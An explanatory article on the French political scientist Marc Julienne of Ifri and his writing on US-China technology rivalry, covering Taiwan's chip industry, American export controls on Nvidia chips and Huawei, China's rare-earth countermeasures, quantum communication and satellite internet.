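# Marc Julienne on US-China technology rivalry, semiconductors and export controls

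## Who Marc Julienne is and what the technology dispute is about

Marc Julienne is a political scientist who directs the Center for Asian Studies at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), an independent research foundation in Paris. He studies China's foreign and security policy, and much of his recent writing concerns China's rivalry with the United States. Technology is now a large part of that rivalry. The United States restricts what Chinese companies may buy from American suppliers and their partners, while China spends heavily to make what it used to import. The dispute covers technologies from telephone networks to satellites. Semiconductors, or chips, matter most because artificial intelligence (AI) depends on them and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own.

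### From defence studies to technology

Julienne earned his doctorate at the National Institute of Oriental Languages and Civilizations in Paris, where he now teaches the international relations of Northeast Asia. According to Ifri, he worked for four years as a research fellow at the Foundation for Strategic Research, a Paris institute for defence and security studies. He was also a visiting fellow in Berlin (2015), at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences (2017) and at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taipei (2023). He joined Ifri in 2020 as head of China research, still held that post in April 2023, and was running the centre by January 2025.

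Ifri lists five fields for him: China's foreign policy, its defence and security policy, its domestic politics, Taiwan, and the Chinese and Taiwanese space programmes. Space is the only technology among them. When he appeared on Ifri's podcast in 2025, the institute presented him as a specialist on China's armed forces, and the topics included the hypersonic missiles and underwater drones that Beijing had just paraded. He comes to technology, in other words, from security and foreign policy. The writings of his that bear on it, with the dates that Ifri gives, include three on space and one on quantum science:

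- *China in the Race to Low Earth Orbit* (April 2023), on Guowang, the satellite internet network that a Chinese state company has the task of building.
- *Racing to the Moon* (October 2023), on Chinese and American plans for crewed scientific stations on the lunar surface.
- *China's Quest for a Quantum Leap* (October 2024), on Beijing's hope that quantum science will shift the balance of power.
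- *Taiwan's Rising Space Program* (November 2024), on the space industry that Taiwan has been building up since 2020.
- A chapter on France with his Ifri colleague John Seaman (June 2025), which PubAffairs Bruxelles summarised, on how Paris places itself between the two powers. It belongs to a report by the European Think-tank Network on China (ETNC), whose reports compare national policies towards China country by country.
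- *Trump II and Asia* (September 2025), an article in French on Donald Trump's pressure on Asian partners and his renewed trade war with Beijing.

None of these is about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, or export controls on chips, the rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to a foreign buyer. Other people at Ifri have done most of that work. In Gomart and Hecker's collection of sixteen short texts, *Chine/États-Unis* (2023), for example, Julienne wrote the chapter on China's aims, where he argues that matching the Americans in every field would take decades and that Beijing therefore bets on leaps in fields such as AI and quantum science. He also wrote the chapter on the space race and co-wrote the one on Taiwan with Jérémy Bachelier and Élie Tenenbaum of Ifri's security studies centre. The chapter on semiconductors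 is by Mathilde Velliet, then a researcher in the institute's programme on the geopolitics of technology. Velliet and Seaman had also written Ifri's commentary on the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022.

In *The Indo-Pacific and Trump II*, a paper on Asia that he edited at the start of Trump's second term, Julienne (2025) calls the technology contest the "epicenter" of the US-China rivalry. He dates the contest to 2019, when Trump acted against Huawei and other Chinese firms. His views on chips in particular appear mainly in his writing on Taiwan.

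### How companies make a chip, and why AI needs so many

A chip is a sliver of silicon that can hold billions of transistors, tiny switches whose on and off states represent numbers. Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. Nvidia, the American company that leads in AI chips (processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models), designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economic directorate, notes that Taiwan has its own design companies, including MediaTek, Novatek and Realtek. China has Huawei, but according to an analysis from the Institut Montaigne, another Paris think tank, it cannot rival Nvidia in design.

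A factory then prints the circuit onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto the film, and chemicals or electrically charged gas cut the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, layer upon layer. A company that manufactures other firms' designs is called a foundry, and the most important foundry in the world is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC itself depends on foreign suppliers. In *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Maremonti compares the European and Taiwanese industries and finds that Europe leads in chipmaking tools, the machines used to manufacture chips. The best-known European supplier is the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. Japan is another essential source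 of chipmaking tools.

In the last step, a company cuts the wafer into separate chips, connects each one to the wiring that will carry its signals, and seals it. The Taiwanese firms ASE and Powertech are prominent in this work, called packaging. It used to be the easy part, but it no longer is for AI chips, because the processor has to sit right beside stacks of very fast memory, and fitting them together is delicate. The memory comes mainly from South Korea, whose Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the world market (Global Taiwan Institute, 2026).

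AI needs large numbers of these chips because it requires so much arithmetic. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes enormous quantities of text. Each operation is simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but a single processor would take centuries to train a leading model. Developers therefore divide the work among many thousands of chips running in parallel. Answering users' questions then takes more chips for as long as the model is in service. The important measure for a lab or a country is its computing capacity, the total amount of calculation its AI chips can perform.

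Both more chips and better chips raise that total. Manufacturers label each generation in nanometres (nm), with a smaller number for a newer generation, although the label no longer measures any particular part of the chip. According to the Institut Montaigne, TSMC's step from 3 nm to 2 nm improved speed and energy efficiency by 10 to 15%. Such gains multiply over several generations, so a country that has to make do with older chips needs more of them, and more electricity, for the same result.

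Taiwan's leverage comes from manufacturing. The island makes only about a fifth of the world's chips but has about 90 to 92% of the capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (those that calculate rather than store data), according to *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), which counts generations below 10 nm as advanced. China Observers gives a lower figure, 71% of advanced capacity in 2021, and expects it to fall to 58% by 2030. The two estimates probably differ in what they count as advanced. New factories in the United States, Japan, South Korea and China are slowly reducing Taiwan's share. For the most advanced chips, DG Trésor puts TSMC three generations, or about ten years, ahead of its competitors, though this figure is rough because each company names its own generations.

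No country controls every step of the supply chain, and a government that controls one step can put pressure on the others. Long before its dispute with China, the United States had a trade conflict with Japan in the mid-1980s, when the Reagan administration worried about lost competitiveness. That conflict led to a special arrangement on semiconductors in 1986, according to IRIS (2026), a French institute for strategic affairs. Duchâtel and Sel (2026) write in *A New Economic Security Consensus?* that Washington and Beijing now both treat control over the supply chain as a matter of national security.

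### Taiwan in Julienne's analysis

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC. China's leaders describe unification as a historical mission and refuse to renounce force, and in recent years they have rehearsed a possible blockade in military exercises, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). The United States values the island for more than one reason, and Julienne does not always weigh those reasons the same way in his texts.

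In the 2023 collection, Julienne, Bachelier and Tenenbaum wrote that Taiwan has an essential role in high-technology supply chains but matters above all for its location. It is the key point in the first island chain, the string of islands off China's coast that limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific. If Beijing controlled Taiwan, it could base nuclear submarines there that could quickly disappear into deep water, a threat that Washington considers unacceptable. They wrote that American credibility was also at stake, because if the United States failed to help Taiwan, its other allies would doubt its promises.

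Semiconductors became more prominent in Julienne's work in January 2025, in the chapter on Taiwan that he wrote with Seaman for *The Indo-Pacific and Trump II*. They write that semiconductors are "at the heart of the strategic relationship" between Washington and Taipei and explain the American trade deficit with the island, which was $67 billion in 2024. Taiwanese governments have traditionally given Washington two reasons to support them, that the island is a democracy facing an autocracy and that the world economy cannot do without its chips. Seaman and Julienne expected Trump to be indifferent to the first argument and more receptive to the second.

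The fullest treatment came a year later in *The U.S. Policy Toward Taiwan Beyond Donald Trump*, where Chu and Julienne (2026) examine what keeps American policy toward Taiwan stable when the president is unpredictable. (Peter Chu is a doctoral candidate at the University of Edinburgh and a former visiting fellow at Ifri.) They cover government agencies, Congress and the American technology industry, and the section on industry is entirely about chips. Under pressure from Trump, who accuses Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry, TSMC added $100 billion to the $65 billion it was already investing in Arizona factories. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government agreed to guarantee another $250 billion in credit.

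American companies have also invested in Taiwan. Nvidia obtained permission in October 2025 to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary, Google opened a centre in Taipei that is its largest for AI hardware engineering outside the United States, and Amazon's cloud business launched a multi-billion-dollar group of data centres on the island. Chu and Julienne conclude from this that American competitiveness "largely depends on Taiwan's stability" and that Washington has strong reasons to keep up its security assistance. Taiwan's chip industry, in turn, needs American customers, investment and technology to stay ahead. Chu and Julienne treat chips mainly as a tie between Washington and Taipei. They say very little about keeping chips from China and do not discuss American export controls.

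Chips seem to have gained importance across these three texts, but the analysis remains strategic at its core. The shift in emphasis from geography to chips need not mean a change of mind, since part of it surely comes from the texts' different subjects. Two defence specialists helped to write the first, while the last maps American interest groups. Chu and Julienne's conclusion also still considers the island chain alongside the supply chain.

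The weak point of the 2026 argument is TSMC's expansion in Arizona. If TSMC builds enough there, the United States will need Taiwan less and have less of the incentive to protect it that Chu and Julienne rely on. They reply that the United States will not become self-reliant in chip manufacturing in the medium term, and the evidence so far supports them. The Arizona plant began high-volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, and in 2025 TSMC was moving to large-scale production of 2 nm chips in Taiwan. The Institut Montaigne also expected Nvidia and Apple to still depend on Taiwan in 2028, whatever happens to tariffs. But this reply covers only the medium term, and an incentive to protect Taiwan does not mean the United States would decide to fight for it. Chu and Julienne themselves call Trump's personal view of American interests in Taiwan unclear.

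We can't predict what China will do from America's need for Taiwanese chips. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne doubts the popular "silicon shield" theory, which holds that Taiwan's chip industry is too valuable for Beijing to risk a war over the island. He finds it "not very convincing", Taiwan News reported, because China ranks other priorities above Taiwan's chips. His view fits Julienne's work better than the theory does. The case Julienne makes with Chu concerns American motives, and the Chinese ambitions he describes elsewhere do not depend on TSMC.

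Taiwan's chip factories are vulnerable even without an invasion because they run on imported energy. Chu and Julienne call energy the island's greatest strategic weakness, and the war with Iran in 2026 supported their assessment within weeks of publication. Iranian attacks disrupted Qatar's gas industry, which also supplies helium, a gas that chip factories use at several stages. In *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, another study from Julienne's centre, Simorre (2026) estimates that Qatar provided about 34% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas imports in 2025, enough for some 16% of its electricity. The United States provided about 10% of the imports. A bipartisan bill that senators introduced in September 2025 would raise the American share, and Chu and Julienne count it among the signs of Congress's commitment.

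## American controls on chips and on Huawei

Julienne dates the technology contest to 2019, and the American chip rules began that year with the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei. Washington has since extended its controls to China as a whole, and to investment as well as goods. Under Trump's second administration, it has also begun to allow some of the sales it had blocked, in exchange for payment.

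### The sanctions on Huawei

On 15 May 2019 the administration announced that it would add Huawei to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. The listing covered American goods, plus foreign goods in which controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of the value. TSMC could go on supplying the chips that it manufactured in Taiwan to Huawei's designs, because the American share of their value was much lower than that. Ifri's *5G and the US-China Tech Rivalry* overstated the listing's scope in describing it as "banning all access to US technology", from microchips to critical software.

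In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap by basing its controls on how a chip was made instead of what it contained. Factories that used certain American tools or software, as practically every advanced factory does, now needed a licence to make chips for Huawei that Huawei had designed. In August the department extended the requirement to chips that other companies had designed, and TSMC stopped its deliveries to Huawei in September. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule. It lets Washington regulate sales from a Taiwanese company to a Chinese one even when no American company takes part, and much of the later policy depends on it.

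Huawei was then the world's largest supplier of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. In a 2022 study for Ifri, Nocetti finds that the sanctions curbed the company's expansion abroad and disrupted its supply chain at a time when 5G had barely begun.

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its export controls from listed companies to China as a whole. Velliet and Seaman (2022) called the new rules a break with more than twenty years of American doctrine, partly because they targeted China specifically. The title of Velliet's later article, *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, describes the change. Export controls had mainly been used to keep weapons technology out of dangerous hands, and now they were also used to preserve the American lead over China.

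The rules required a licence for the most powerful AI chips and for computers containing them. They also covered chipmaking tools bound for Chinese factories that made logic chips of the 14 or 16 nm generation or better, or advanced memory. American citizens and residents needed permission to help such factories, even when no American goods were involved. For AI chips, the Commerce Department set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

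- *Performance.* Multiply the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800.
- *Link speed.* Add up the data that the chip can exchange with other chips each second. The limit was 600 gigabytes.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore reached both limits, the second one exactly. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and had the same score, but its links carried only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, because the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less.

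In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to require a licence. This covered the A800, which scored 4,992. A second test divided the score by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that manufacturers could not avoid the limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones. Chips scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if the result was 5.92 or more. The A800 was also above this limit, since 4,992 divided by its area of 826 is about 6.04. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 that was the lowest limit for a chip of its size.

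| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Thresholds of October 2022 | Thresholds of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |

American makers of chipmaking tools have foreign competitors, so China could have replaced part of what it lost if the Netherlands and Japan had kept selling freely. At the end of January 2023, Washington got both governments to agree to new limits. Velliet, whom a news site quoted in Ifri's *Semiconductors*, asked at the time how advanced a machine would have to be before the limits applied. Both governments specified the equipment in national rules some months later. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment from July, and the Netherlands required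 them for the more capable of ASML's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines from September. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China.

In August 2023 President Biden also ordered the Treasury to prohibit some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and to require notice of others. The rationale was that American investors bring contacts and expertise as well as money. The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office.

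### Minerals for chips

China responded to the American chip restrictions by requiring export licences for raw materials, according to Seaman's chapter in Ifri's yearbook (2026). Beijing started with gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023, then added graphite, antimony and tungsten. In April 2025 it extended the controls to rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for permanent magnets in both civilian and military goods. China produces about 70% of the world's rare earths, according to IRIS.

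These licences changed the bargaining. *Tech War 2.0* (European Union Institute for Security Studies, 2025) describes how a struggle over high technology became a contest over cheap materials that every industry needs. Trump lowered his tariffs soon after Beijing cut supplies. In April 2025 his administration had required Nvidia to get a licence to export even the H20. In July it promised to grant those licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

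The two governments continued to take measures against each other through the autumn. Beijing opened investigations into the American chip sector just before trade talks in Madrid, according to Fortune's *New round of China trade talks to cover tariffs and TikTok's fate* (2025). At the end of September Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October Beijing claimed control over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington had claimed control over goods made with American tools in the Huawei case. Under a truce reached within weeks, China suspended its October measures until November 2026, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year.

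In December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which The Guardian Nigeria described as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, in return for a 25% fee. The H200's score is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times that of the H20. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case (Kozlowskyj, *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, 2026). The new policy covers chips with a score below 21,000, which leaves out Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

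The mineral concessions probably explain the tariff cuts and the truce. They explain the H200 decision less well, because Washington had already obtained them when it made that decision, more than a month after the truce. Nvidia had been lobbying hard for access to the Chinese market, and the fee gave Trump a result he could announce.

Beijing did not simply accept the offer. In September 2025 China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. In November Deutsche Welle's Chinese service (2025) relayed a Reuters report that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Many Chinese commentators saw the H200 as a Trojan horse that would keep China dependent, according to The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal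 anxieties on both sides* (2026). Chinese companies were keener, and Kozlowskyj counts orders for more than two million H200s.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The Trump administration appears to have since loosened chip controls, while some members of Congress have tried to tighten them. Around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the administration reportedly cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, according to BISI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. Representative Gregory Meeks had introduced a bill before the summit to block such sales. By early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Its title suggests that lawmakers wanted Trump's agreement before going ahead.

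The administration itself has tightened the rules on computing abroad and now regulates the use of a chip as well as its destination. The older controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese lab could rent Nvidia processors in a foreign data center without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing capacity to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

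Beijing is preparing to control exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add forty technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026). The draft covers the source code and weights (the numbers that training produces) of large models that pass a performance threshold. Bloomberg put that threshold at two trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten best models, but the draft leaves the figure open. The consultation ran until 15 November, but companies already have to register provisionally. China's earlier controls exploited a monopoly on raw materials, while these would protect an advanced product by restricting its export based on performance,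 as Washington has done with chips since 2022.

### What Julienne thinks Washington wants

In his chapter of the January 2025 note on the Indo-Pacific, Julienne expected "a certain constancy in the fundamentals" of the rivalry, based on Trump's first term and new appointments. Trump had presented China as a threat since the 2016 campaign, and Biden had then concentrated on the technology race. The new team was full of people with hard positions on China, such as Marco Rubio and Elbridge Colby. Julienne granted that Trump likes deals, but did not expect "the lure of the deal" to outweigh the danger that most of Trump's advisers saw in China.

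The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with that expectation. Trump let China buy a chip that the existing rules treated as a security risk, and he took a share of the price. He had made a similar deal in his first term. In 2018 his administration cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, then lifted the ban within months in exchange for a $1 billion fine, after Trump had publicly taken up the company's case with Xi Jinping. Julienne names ZTE among the targets of Trump's hard line but doesn't mention how the affair ended. He also considered whether Elon Musk might soften the policy, and thought Musk would not prevail over the rest of Trump's circle. The businessman who pressed for AI chip sales was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

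By September 2025 Julienne had adjusted his account. "Trump II and Asia" still holds that Washington sees China as its principal rival and prioritizes the Indo-Pacific. But the article's summary in Ifri's *politique étrangère* (2025) adds that this continuity does not explain the upheaval in Trump's treatment of his Asian partners, or even of China. Trump took a harder line with America's traditional partners before starting a trade war with Beijing that was more intense than the first. This account fits the record better because it separates a fairly stable aim from very unstable conduct. It does not show which controls Trump would trade away, and Julienne offers little help on chips. His chapter on China in Ifri's yearbook for 2026, *Chine* (2025), mentions the tighter semiconductor controls of March 2025 and a later ban on AI chip exports, but does not assess whether either was wise or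 effective.

### How he expects Beijing to respond

In his January 2025 chapter, Julienne wrote that China's leaders feared a new trade war because the economy depended on exports while property and consumption were weak. He expected them to prepare countermeasures, and pointed to the embargo Beijing had already declared on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. He said such measures could be a "double-edged sword" because they encourage Americans and Europeans to look for other suppliers. "Trump II and Asia" was firmer about Beijing's intentions, stating that the Chinese authorities would not accept the trade war without fighting back.

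Julienne correctly expected Beijing to retaliate with rare earths, but he seems to have underestimated how well this would work. The yearbook chapter recounts how tariffs climbed to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones before negotiators in Geneva cut them to 30% and 10% in May 2025. It treats American pressure as powerful and Beijing's assurance as partly a pose, because even a 30% tariff would weigh heavily on the Chinese economy. The chapter does mention rare earths, but as a source of pressure on European industry. According to a PubAffairs Bruxelles analysis of the 2026 Beijing summit, they convinced Washington that Beijing would have the upper hand if the confrontation resumed.

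His warning about the double-edged sword may still prove correct. Institut Montaigne notes that many observers compared the rare-earth ban to a nuclear deterrent, and suggests that Beijing may have used it too early. Such a threat weakens once the other side has new mines and refineries, but those take years to build, and Washington made its concessions within months.

### A truce or a lasting contest

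On 22 September 2025 Julienne took part in a debate on Arte television about whether China and the United States were de-escalating. The two countries had agreed a trade truce that summer, and their presidents had just spoken by telephone. In his yearbook chapter, published the same month, Julienne thought it unlikely that the trade relationship would improve despite the negotiations, because the rivalry is "structural". Ifri's podcast that autumn covered the wider rivalry, including China's efforts to win over emerging powers and Taiwan's confidence in American help.

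Julienne was too pessimistic about trade. The truce of autumn 2025 led to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and a state visit by Xi to the United States in September. *Le sommet Xi-Trump insuffle un regain de confiance* (2026), an account of the second visit by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with cooperation as its main pillar. State media have good reason to use such language, but the lower tariffs and the chip licences were real changes.

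Events fit Julienne's view of the rivalry itself better. BISI considers the May summit a way to stabilise relations rather than a reset. Puel's *Trump et Xi Jinping ne sont pas en train de faire la paix* (2026) rejects the idea that the two leaders are making peace. The timing of the data-center rule also supports this reading. On 19 November 2026, the day the rule took effect, Trump was in Shenzhen with Xi and Vladimir Putin, as RTL's *Une diplomatie de la communication et de l'affichage* (2026) reported.

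The claim that the rivalry is structural risks being too easy to defend, because its supporters can treat any new restriction as proof and dismiss any new licence as temporary. The claim would be easier to test if they said which restrictions would survive a deal. So far Trump has been willing to negotiate over chips a generation behind Nvidia's best, and over how widely the Entity List applies. The limits on the most advanced chipmaking tools have lasted through both administrations.

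## China's drive for technological self-reliance and the AI race

The Chinese government has responded to foreign restrictions by pursuing technological self-reliance, which means making critical technologies at home so that other governments cannot cut off its supply. Julienne has studied this effort most closely in quantum science, which uses the behaviour of single particles to calculate, measure and communicate. He covered the field at length in *Le rêve quantique chinois* (2022) and returned to it in the policy brief *China's Quest for a Quantum Leap* (October 2024). As early as 2016, in their plan for scientific innovation, Chinese planners ranked the quantum computer second among the technologies that could upset the existing order, behind the mobile internet and ahead of AI.

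### How quantum key distribution works

Two people who want to exchange secret messages need a key, a random string of ones and zeros that nobody else knows. The sender scrambles the message with the key, and the receiver uses the key to unscramble it. Getting the key to both of them is difficult. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, such as factoring a very large number. In the 1990s the American scientist Peter Shor showed that a powerful quantum computer could solve them.

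Quantum key distribution protects the key with physics instead. In the simplest version, the sender puts each bit of the key on a single photon, a particle of light, using one of two settings at random. The receiver also measures each photon with a random setting. They then compare settings openly, without revealing the bits, and keep only the photons for which their settings matched. A spy who intercepts a photon cannot copy it and has to guess the setting. Half of the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess disturbs the photon, which makes the receiver read the wrong bit half the time. Intercepting every photon therefore corrupts ½ × ½ = 25% of the key. If the two users compare 20 bits, the chance that they notice nothing is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. The scrambled message itself travels over an ordinary line.

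Ifri's summary of the 2024 brief describes such networks as "virtually unhackable", but Julienne's earlier study shows that this depends on distance. Only about 1% of photons survive 100 km of glass fibre, so one in 10,000 would survive 200 km. The line between Beijing and Shanghai, which opened in 2017 and runs for more than 2,000 km, therefore has 32 relay stations that regenerate the key. Anyone who controlled a relay could read the key, and Julienne points out that the line is not entirely secure.

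Light fades much less in space. China launched the satellite Mozi in August 2016, and a year later it supplied the encryption key for a video call between Beijing and Vienna. The satellite itself held the key, which was a weakness. Chinese scientists removed it in 2020 by having Mozi send linked ("entangled") pairs of photons to two stations 1,120 km apart, so that the key existed only on the ground. But the rate of key generation fell from about 1,000 bits a second to 0.1. Mozi is in view for some six minutes at a time, long enough to produce 36 bits at that rate, but a common encryption key has 256. A second satellite, Jinan-1, followed in July 2022, according to a timeline from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

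### Pan Jianwei and the Chinese state

Pan Jianwei, of the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, is the physicist behind both the Beijing-Shanghai line and Mozi. He took his doctorate in Vienna under Anton Zeilinger, worked in Heidelberg on a European Union fellowship and returned to China in 2008. Pan and Zeilinger both wanted a quantum satellite and agreed to collaborate on whichever project found funding first. The European Space Agency rejected the idea because, according to the French physicist Pierre Lemonde, it lacked scientific ambition, and China funded the satellite instead. Julienne accepts that Mozi produced no fundamental discovery, but he thinks the Chinese wanted usable technology from the start.

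Julienne's account gives the Party and the state a central role. At a Politburo study session on quantum technology in October 2020, Xi Jinping praised China's progress but admitted to "many shortcomings". Julienne added up the funding for the science ministry's main quantum programme and got about 1.35 billion yuan (€176 million) for 2016 to 2020. This excludes the Mozi satellite, military and provincial spending, and the universities' own budgets. He believes the real total is among the largest in the world, but mistrusts the figure of $10 billion that some reports give without a source or method.

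Some of the initiative came from outside the central government, however. Pan and his university started the Hefei cluster well before Beijing formally endorsed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs*, and at least twelve provinces have since drawn up their own quantum plans.

Julienne's judgement that China is strongest in quantum communication has held up. SIPRI's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025) places China and the European Union ahead in the early deployment of quantum-secure networks. The United States still leads in quantum computing, but China is closing the gap quickly, according to *China Pulls Ahead in Quantum Communications Security* (2026). Julienne was wary of Chinese announcements about computing from the start. In December 2020, Pan's group reported that its Jiuzhang processor had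 completed in 200 seconds a calculation that would take a leading supercomputer 2.5 billion years. Julienne cited physicists who objected that such comparisons ignore the machines' high error rates, and he noted that the calculation had no scientific or practical use. He was similarly cautious about weapons in the magazine *Le Point* in June 2025, explaining why Chinese arms still trailed American ones despite highly publicised breakthroughs.

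The 2024 brief also describes three things that might hold China back: low private investment, the industry's heavy reliance on the state, and tension with Washington, which could cut it off from essential technologies. The reliance on public money may be less of a handicap than it sounds. Cheung (2026), in *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs*, describes several layers of state-aligned funds that provide patient investment, which relieves companies of commercial pressure and lets them concentrate on deployment. However, this funding does not create customers, and it is still unclear how many private firms would pay for quantum-secured lines.

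China has already begun to lose access to foreign technology. In November 2021 Washington put QuantumCTek, a company that grew out of Pan's university, on the Entity List, a move Julienne likened to the sanctions on 5G and semiconductors. In September 2024 the Commerce Department also began to require export licences for components such as dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computers, with a presumption of refusal for China, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. Yet the Hefei company Origin Quantum is preparing to export its own refrigerator to countries such as South Africa, Russia and Iran. MERICS's *China starts exporting quantum computers* also records QuantumCTek's sale of a 25-qubit computer to an undisclosed foreign buyer (a qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit). That computer is modest, since Pan's group had built one with 66 qubits by 2021, but Chinese suppliers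 are filling some of the gaps.

### A satellite network that has to reach thousands

China starts from a weaker position in satellite internet, which the American company SpaceX dominates with Starlink. Julienne's *China in the Race to Low Earth Orbit* (Ifri, 2023) examines Guowang, China's planned network. In April 2021 Beijing created a state-owned company, China SatNet, to combine and speed up several scattered programmes. China asked the International Telecommunication Union for room for 12,992 satellites, roughly 1,000 more than Starlink had permission for at the time. Established state companies and start-ups such as GalaxySpace were to help, and local governments were to build factories and launch sites. The paper lists the obstacles as finance in a weak economy, an unproven business model and the rivalry with the United States.

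The project has moved slowly. According to The Space Review, the first four launches, which began in December 2024, carried only 34 working satellites in total. At that rate the full network would need about 1,500 launches, and MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* gives 2030 as the target date. China has since launched more often, but it also needs to carry far more satellites per launch. SatNet fell behind some commercial Chinese rivals. Jamestown Foundation's *A 'Chinese Starlink' Launches New Era for Domestic Space Industry* mentions corruption as a possible reason for the lag, since the Party's disciplinary commission announced an investigation of the company in March 2023.

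In both quantum communication and satellite internet, the government backed a technology with military and commercial uses, and Julienne worries about money and American pressure. The results differ because the tasks are different. Quantum communication required an outstanding team, a satellite or two and a state that wanted secure lines, and no foreign company was far ahead. Guowang needs cheap rockets and thousands of satellites, and it has to compete with a company that already has millions of subscribers. The two programmes also started differently. Scientists in Hefei already had a working programme that the state could expand, while the state created SatNet, which then had to put a programme together.

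### Chips, AI and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Julienne does not extend these cases to chips, but chipmaking looks much more like Guowang than Mozi, because a single excellent chip is worth very little. A foundry has to make millions with few defects, at a price customers will pay, while competing with TSMC. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, observed before the main American controls that state money had helped China achieve some success in hypersonic weapons but only limited progress in semiconductors.

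China has since made considerable progress toward technological self-reliance. After losing access to Google's Android, Huawei moved its phones to its own operating system, and it now sells a laptop with a Chinese processor, the Kirin X90. IRIS (2025) describes the processor as a 5 nm chip, but the Canadian firm TechInsights took the laptop apart and found that the chip was made with the older 7 nm process. Chinese foundries lack ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they print the finest patterns with older equipment in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects.

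AI models fit neither of Julienne's cases well. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund, and private companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot compete for users, so the shortage of private investment he found in quantum science is a smaller problem in AI. His studies of technology do not assess DeepSeek or Nvidia, and his remarks on AI mostly concern its place in Beijing's strategy. In 2022 he noted that the government's 2017 AI plan aimed to combine AI with quantum computing. He also addressed the old question of whether an authoritarian state can innovate. China's quantum work seemed to him to prove that it could make rapid progress, although its scientists had so far stood out more for new experiments than for fundamental discoveries. The Party's tightening control over universities and the digital industry seemed harmful to him, unless the Party protected some strategic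 fields, as Mao had protected nuclear physics and missiles.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 supports the more optimistic half of that judgement. Its R1 model roughly matched the reasoning ability of leading American systems at a much lower reported cost. In *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, Julienne's Ifri colleague Pajot (2025) considered R1 a significant optimisation of existing technology rather than a revolution. He doubted some of the company's figures, but thought the model called into question the industry's reliance on computing capacity alone.

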